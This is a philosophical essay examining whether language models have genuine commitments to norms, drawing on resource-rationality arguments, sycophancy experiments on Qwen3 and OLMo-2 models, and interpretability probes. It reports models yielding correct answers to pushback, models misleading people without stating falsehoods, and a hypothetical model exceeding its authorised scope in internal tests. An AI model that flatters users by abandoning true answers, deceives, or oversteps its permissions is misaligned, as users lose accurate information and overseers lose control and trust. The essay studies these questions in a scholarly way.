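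Fleig-Goldstein could say that the smoker has two conflicting commitments, one to smoking and one to giving up. He allows commitments to any end, including bad ones, so a person could be committed to smoking, like Bilgrami's actor who thinks he should learn to smoke for a part. But this woman isn't. Fleig-Goldstein himself says that being disposed to develop a habit of scrolling through social media doesn't mean you think you ought to scroll. Likewise, the smoker's disposition to smoke doesn't mean she thinks she ought to, however resourceful she is.

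He could also point out that a nicotine patch might end her pursuit of cigarettes. But that would only be another breaking point, and on his view a commitment can have many.

The man who hates the taste of meat raises the same problem. Suppose he would eat it only if he were starving, while the vegetarian would eat it if she were starving or if she were hungry and drunk at a wedding. His breaking points are a proper subset of hers, so under the definition he is *more* strongly committed to not eating meat. We could prevent this comparison by finding a cook who can make meat taste good to him, which would give him another breaking point, but he would still count as having a commitment even though he only dislikes the taste.

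### Who chooses the goal?

The experimenter chooses the goal in Fleig-Goldstein's test so that nobody has to guess which goal the system has. But the same behaviour can serve several goals. If the dog leaves the food alone even when the family puts out a better joint of beef, she does well both at leaving food alone and at avoiding a scolding. The two goals can lead to different behaviour only when the family leaves the room.

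Fleig-Goldstein thinks dogs that resist considerable temptation have limited commitments, though too weak for us to hold the dogs morally responsible. He may be right that such dogs have a stronger commitment to something. But we can't learn what it is from the experimenter's choice of goal, and if the experimenter chose a different goal, the same dog would seem more or less committed.

The choice also affects what counts as a failure. In the invented example, A looked at fault because we cared only about accuracy. Lieder and Griffiths would also subtract the cost of A's time. Suppose a right answer is worth v and each second costs c. Reading the list is then better than inspecting a spoonful only if

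0.98v − 40c > 0.70v − 5c,

which simplifies to v > 125c. If a right answer is worth less to A than 125 seconds of its time, A is sensible to stay with the spoonful. It fails at our goal but not at its own.

This objection weakens inferences from failure more than inferences from success. If B does well at our goal under many different limits, it must be pursuing that goal or one that closely matches it. But if A does badly, we need to know whether it ever accepted the goal before we can call it uncommitted rather than just uninterested.

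### One more constraint

A may also have kept inspecting spoonfuls because it can't read, so the list of ingredients was never any use to it. If we add this limit to A's constraints, inspecting a spoonful is the best strategy in S(C′), and A is resource-rational after all.

Fleig-Goldstein accepts that any system is resource-rational relative to a large enough set of constraints, and says that failing to change strategy reflects a constraint. But his definition of meta-reflection requires a system to remain resource-rational when its limits change. If we can add constraints after seeing what a system does, every system meets this requirement.

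Critics of resource-rationality raised a similar worry in commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's article. Bates, Sims and Jacobs complain that the approach doesn't limit what can count as a constraint. Davis and Marcus write that "in the limit, the claim is meaningless", since whatever a brain does is constrained by its architecture. *The roots of rationality* also mentions a "lingering concern" that, without clear constraints, researchers could explain everything as optimal in some form.

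Lieder and Griffiths reply that they assume people are roughly optimal to find good hypotheses about how people think, not to prove that people are rational. Icard's *Resource Rationality* gives the theory two roles, as a standard for assessing thinkers and as a source of scientific hypotheses. The reply works for the second role, but Fleig-Goldstein also needs the first, because his test requires judging whether a system did the best it could.

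Fleig-Goldstein has some protection against invented excuses. A constraint must be a material fact, and his companion paper adds that it should improve predictions elsewhere. But an example in that paper shows how hard the second requirement can be to meet. Someone learning which insects sting would ideally consider every possible way of grouping the insects she has seen, but there are far too many. People behave roughly as if they kept a single grouping in mind. In simulations that Fleig-Goldstein describes, Icard found that keeping ten did better. Icard suggested that even a second grouping might not be worthwhile if the effort of keeping it outweighed 1–2% of the difference between the payoffs for a right and a wrong prediction. Counting that effort makes people's behavior optimal again, but Fleig-Goldstein leaves it to future research to show that the effort also explains other results.

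Experimenters could make his test stricter by listing a system's constraints before changing any of them. They could also check whether A ever reads anything, or teach it to read and try again. These steps would work well for A but less well for the stream. If a stream runs into a hollow and stays there when a lower valley lies just over the ridge, we can say either that it failed to adapt or that its inability to flow uphill is one of its constraints. The test's result depends on which description we choose, and no fact about the stream settles that choice.

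### Does the evidence entail a commitment?

Fleig-Goldstein claims that observing meta-reflection has an important advantage over asking a machine what it is committed to. The machine's answer is only fallible evidence of a hidden state, since it might be lying. But if we observe meta-reflection under certain changes, he says, this "deductively entails" that the system has a bounded commitment. We could be wrong only about what it would do under changes we haven't tried.

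The entailment holds only if meta-reflection is sufficient for commitment, which is the claim in dispute. Someone who believes that everyone who cries at a funeral loved the person who died can validly deduce that a crying mourner loved that person, but the deduction gives us no reason to accept the belief. The smoker's case gives us a reason to doubt that meta-reflection is sufficient, and observing more of her ingenuity would not remove that reason.

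We could also think we had observed meta-reflection when we hadn't. Suppose we give a system 35 seconds for each stew. It doesn't have time to read the list, but it can inspect seven spoonfuls and go with the majority. If its mistakes about different spoonfuls are independent, it will be right about 87% of the time, compared with 70% if it inspects only one. If we hadn't thought of this strategy, we would wrongly credit a system that stopped after one spoonful with meta-reflection.

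Fleig-Goldstein himself warns in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* that researchers can misjudge what ideal performance would be. Lieder and Griffiths say nobody has yet overcome the many difficulties in testing whether people are resource-rational. Fleig-Goldstein's evidence is therefore fallible too, even before anyone generalises from it.

The test would be more informative if the participants chose the goal. Experimenters could have them adopt rules first, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, then vary how much time they had, and then show them where they had broken their own rules. If a participant found new ways to keep to her rule when time was short, and corrected the breaches that remained, she would meet Bilgrami's condition and, at least for those changes, Fleig-Goldstein's. The smoker would meet only Fleig-Goldstein's, because she wouldn't adopt the rule "keep smoking".

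## Whether current language models have commitments

Unlike the dog, a language model can be asked to adopt a rule, and it will readily agree. A language model is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They then train it further to give the kinds of answers people want. If you ask such a model whether it is committed to telling the truth, it will probably answer yes. That answer is weak evidence, because developers could train a model to give it whether or not the model had the commitment. How the models work and what they do when they make mistakes are better evidence.

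### Real but alien commitments

Fleig-Goldstein thinks current models have genuine but limited commitments. His main example compares two old OpenAI models, GPT-3 and GPT-4. When asked for 3 + 3, GPT-3 would answer 6, but it might apologise and agree if the user objected that the answer was 7. GPT-4 stuck to 6. Because GPT-4 still got the answer right when the false correction made the task harder, he counts this as meta-reflection, and therefore as a bounded commitment to rational norms. It doesn't surprise him that training a model to please people could produce this, because people don't much like someone who agrees with everything.

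The example is weaker than he suggests. His definition concerns one system whose limits change, but the example compares two. He describes GPT-4 as shifting away from a general strategy of deference, although GPT-3 was the one that deferred. A pocket calculator also keeps showing the right answer when its owner insists on a wrong one, so a model's doing the same is evidence of a commitment to the truth only if the model would have given up a wrong answer.

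He discusses failures to give up wrong answers. Some image generators, when asked for a room with no elephant, produced a room with an elephant in it. When the user complained, they often apologised and produced another elephant. He thinks that one such mistake proves little, but that repeating it after every correction shows a strong limit on any commitment the model has. He adds that newer models handle these cases better but still have similar problems.

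He calls the models' commitments "alien" because they fail under different conditions from ours. For example, models tend to lose track of information in the middle of a long text, and they may do a task worse when it is part of a larger one. We know how to respond to a driver who was texting or fell asleep, but he thinks we will have to decide which of the models' unfamiliar failures to excuse. On Bilgrami's account, only the model's response to a failure would matter, however strange the failure was.

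### From training to capacity

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that systems built by optimisation can't respond to norms at all, and that better ones will only imitate commitment better. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A system that responds to norms must treat some acts as forbidden and not merely as costly. Sarma calls this "incommensurability".
2. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross such a boundary, even if continuing has the highest expected value. Sarma calls this "apophatic responsiveness".
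3. In an optimised system, the maximising of an objective determines every internal step and every output.
4. Maximising a single score makes everything tradeable, and a system that always picks the highest-scoring output never simply stops.
5. So an optimised system meets neither requirement.

For language models, the score comes from a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers, a second network learns from those rankings to score answers, and further training adjusts the model so that its answers score higher. Sarma expects the model to sacrifice accuracy if accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user can earn 101.

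Sarma supports the second premise with a regress argument. If the alarm that stops the system worked by reasoning, it would rely on the abilities whose breakdown it is supposed to detect, so it would need another alarm to check it, and so on. It must therefore work more like the pain that makes someone pull a hand off a hot stove.

The third premise is the weakest. The score shapes a model during training, but the network that produces the score normally isn't run when someone later uses the model. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, and a program picks one, often the most probable. That token may begin a refusal or end the reply. A model that would never cross a certain line and a model that would cross it if offered enough in return could both work by outputting the most probable token, so we can't tell them apart by that fact.

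Another objection to Sarma's argument is that evolution optimised human beings too, so the argument seems to show that people can't respond to norms either. Sarma answers that evolution selected for fitness but produced mechanisms that follow their own logic and don't calculate fitness, including those in the prefrontal cortex that let people override their impulses. But training might likewise select for reward and produce mechanisms that don't calculate it, and we would have to study trained networks to find out. Goldstein and Levinstein reject a similar inference, that language models can't represent the world because developers train them only to predict the next word.

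The two requirements also seem too strict. Sarma holds that a system that gives up a boundary under enough pressure never had one, only a strong preference. The woman at the wedding gave hers up to eat lamb. Sarma would say that she kept a capacity she failed to use. That seems right, but the same might be true of a model that gives way under pressure. Many commitments also aren't absolute. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend because she has to take a stranger to hospital can still be committed to keeping her promises.

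Patrick Butlin, a philosopher, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from training by reward. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) compares it with supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples of correct outputs. Both kinds of system meet Dretske's criteria for agency, because they learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. But Butlin counts only those trained by reward as agents, since only that training is sensitive to what the outputs achieve. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) adds that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. An example might be a chess program that works out where each move would lead and picks the one that wins a rook.

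Most chatbots have had both kinds of training, so Butlin's distinction gives some support to calling them agents. They may or may not search ahead in the way he describes. But acting for a reason requires less than having a commitment. The chess program could move its queen for a reason without ever treating the move as one it should not have made.

### Shallow dispositions

Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, attributes models' poor handling of conflicting norms to a lack of reasoning, not to optimisation as such. Developers try to make models helpful, honest and harmless, but these norms can conflict. Millière argues that current training only strengthens dispositions to respond in certain ways to certain requests. When norms conflict, a model may follow whichever one the user's message makes most prominent. People sometimes do this too, but they can also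 stop and consider which norm matters more.

Millière thinks genuine deliberation about norms requires at least four things: noticing conflicts, even in unfamiliar situations; judging how much each norm matters there; settling the conflict in a principled way; and acting on the result. He found that when models write out their reasoning before they answer, the reasoning sometimes mentions a norm that the answer then breaks, so the requirement to act on the result isn't met.

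Such a mismatch is bad for safety, but it doesn't show that a model has no commitment. The woman at the wedding may well have thought "I shouldn't" as she picked up her fork. A model whose written reasoning shows that it recognised a reason still failed to react to that reason, but Fischer and Ravizza's standard allows for some failures of this kind. Bilgrami would ask how the model responded once someone pointed out the breach.

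Millière's evidence comes from models that are now old. He also thought training models to reason about written safety policies was promising, though not yet enough. So unlike Sarma, he thinks better training might solve the problem.

### Challenging right and wrong answers

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tested what the example of 3 + 3 leaves out, by challenging models when they were wrong as well as when they were right. Each trial had four steps:

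1. The model chose one of four answers to a question, without writing out any reasoning.
2. The user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", whether or not the answer was right.
3. The model wrote a reply, which Lee cut off at a fixed number of tokens.
4. Lee recorded the model's final choice.

These are the results for three small, openly available models on MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects:

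| Model | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

With short replies, the challenge did not seem to help the Qwen models, though only Qwen3-8B's drop in accuracy was clearly more than chance. With long replies, both Qwen models became more accurate. OLMo's gains could be due to chance.

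The change in accuracy isn't a good measure of commitment, because it depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is the share of right first answers, k the rate at which the model drops right answers, and c the rate at which it corrects wrong ones, the change is

(1 − a)c − ak,

which is positive only if a < c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, c/(c + k) is about 76%. It began with 66% of its answers right, so the challenge helped. If the questions had been easier and it had begun with 90% right, the same two rates would have made it less accurate.

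A model that reacted to the challenge by switching to another option at random would drop right answers three times as often as it corrected wrong ones, because only one of the three other options could be correct. Qwen3-4B did roughly the reverse when given room to reason. This is part of what we would expect from someone committed to getting the answer right.

But the models may have improved only because they could now reason, not because they were responding to criticism. They had given their first answers without reasoning, and Lee didn't test whether they would improve if they could reason without being challenged. Horowitz's experiment with dogs included a comparison of this kind.

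Lee changed the reply limit, which counts as a constraint in Fleig-Goldstein's account. When the limit rose from 96 to 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B's final accuracy rose from 64.5% to 71.7%, so the model used the extra room. It didn't adapt to having less room, since at a limit of 256 tokens, 83% of its replies ran over and Lee's program cut them off. That would count against the model only if it could detect the limit, and Lee's protocol doesn't include giving it that information. The results therefore suggest the one-sided capacity that Fleig-Goldstein compares to long multiplication. They don't show that the model did as well as it could with either limit, which his definition also requires.

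Bilgrami's condition is harder to apply, partly because models' words of acceptance don't reliably match their corrections. OLMo-2 opened 80% of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but it dropped only about a fifth of its right answers. Its apologies are a poor guide to whether it had made a mistake or would change its answer. Fleig-Goldstein notices the opposite problem in other models, which may correct a serious error while congratulating the user on an excellent observation. Lee's experiment also doesn't show whether a model that corrected one answer would avoid the same mistake later, which the image generators failed to do.

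Qwen3-4B also dropped 11.3% of the right answers that it had given a probability of at least 90%. Sarma regards such yielding, often called sycophancy, as an inevitable result of optimisation. Lee's results are compatible with that, but also show that a model can become much better at correcting its errors without becoming much more likely to yield when it is right. On a set of school science questions, Qwen3-4B dropped 3.6% of its right answers with either limit, while its corrections rose from 21.3% to 49.6%.

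The challenge gave no reason to think the answer was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether the models yield to good arguments in particular. Researchers could test this by giving good arguments against some wrong answers and equally long but bad arguments against some right ones. A system that responds to reasons should yield more often to the good arguments. In a related test, Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason. When replies were short, the instruction made no measurable difference. The model dropped 7.3% of its right answers and corrected 14.2% of its wrong ones with the instruction, compared with 7.9% and 13.4% without it.

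All four of Lee's models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, which may do better or worse on these tests.

### Correcting the user

People also show that they recognise a norm by objecting when others break it, as the children did with the puppet. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how language models object to factual errors. Replies to people seeking information averaged 46.7 lines, and the objection took up only two or three.

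The researchers also measured whether such replies changed people's beliefs. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit refutation reliably moved beliefs towards the truth. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that combined agreement with an indirect objection had a significant effect.

If Brandom is right that a challenge should change what others treat a speaker as entitled to say, many of these objections fail as challenges. But a speaker whose objection has no effect on others may still hold a norm. For example, a shy dinner guest who mumbles an objection to the lamb may care about animals more than a guest who lectures the table.

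### Staying within bounds

A model might break the norm of answering exam questions correctly, or the norm of doing only what it has permission to do. For example, a developer might shelve the release of a new model because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

On Bilgrami's account, these breaches alone don't show that the model had no commitment to staying in scope. We would also need to know whether it treated them as failures once they were noticed, and whether it then did better. On Fleig-Goldstein's account, the breaches show that any such commitment was bounded, but we can't say how weak it was without knowing what led the model to overstep. A model that exceeds its permissions only when its instructions are ambiguous has a stronger commitment than one that also does so whenever it's convenient. Sarma would count the limit on scope as another boundary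 that the model gave up in exchange for something else.

The developer's response fits what Strawson called the "objective" attitude. Withholding a release is a way of managing a system, and a person can think that wise without resenting the model. The decision would have been equally sensible whether the model had a weak commitment or none.

### Looking inside

Behaviour might matter less if researchers could read a model's commitments directly from its internal states. Fleig-Goldstein thinks this won't be feasible for the foreseeable future, relying partly on *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann 2023), which tested two methods for finding out what a model believes. Such methods typically use a probe, a small program that learns to tell from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true or false. The methods failed to generalise in very basic ways,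 and Fleig-Goldstein reports that even adding a "not" to the sentences could make them fail. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that such methods are unlikely to succeed even if models have beliefs.

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, points out that probes used as lie detectors assume that all deception is lying. He shows that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. A model committed to honesty would have to avoid this too, but even a perfect probe for falsehoods would not detect it.

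More recently, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts a model is ready to put into words, rather than for truth. These include concepts the model uses in reasoning without writing them down. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studies Claude, the model made by their employer, Anthropic. To find these concepts, they developed the Jacobian lens, which estimates how each pattern of internal activity affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts.

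Anthropic's summary of the work gives the example of "France". Once this concept is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the whole set of such representations, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more demanding abilities. So the lens seems to find states that help cause the model's reasoning, not just patterns that accompany it.

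Dehaene and Naccache's (2026) outside commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, grew out of several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, and the team revised its report partly in response to their questions. This scrutiny is useful, but it is not an independent replication of the experiments.

These findings weaken Fleig-Goldstein's claim without refuting it. He already accepts that researchers may be able to identify concepts such as "dog", but he doubts that they can identify whole thoughts, or tell whether someone believes, wants or dreads what she is thinking of. If "lamb" and "wrong" were both active in a model, it might be judging that eating lamb is wrong, wondering whether it is, or preparing to report what vegetarians think. To find a commitment, researchers would have to show that such a state also leads the model to correct what it has done.

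Lee took a small step in this direction by looking for signs of what a model would do when challenged, instead of signs of belief. A probe of Qwen3-4B's activity before its first answer helped predict which right answers the model would later drop. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from the model's confidence alone scored 0.797 with long replies, and adding the probe raised the score to 0.841.

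Lee also tried to change the behaviour by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it answered without reasoning. At one strength, the model dropped none of its right answers, compared with 6.1% before, but it also corrected just 1.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 13.8% before. The change had not made the model more committed to the truth, only less likely to revise its answers, whether right or wrong.
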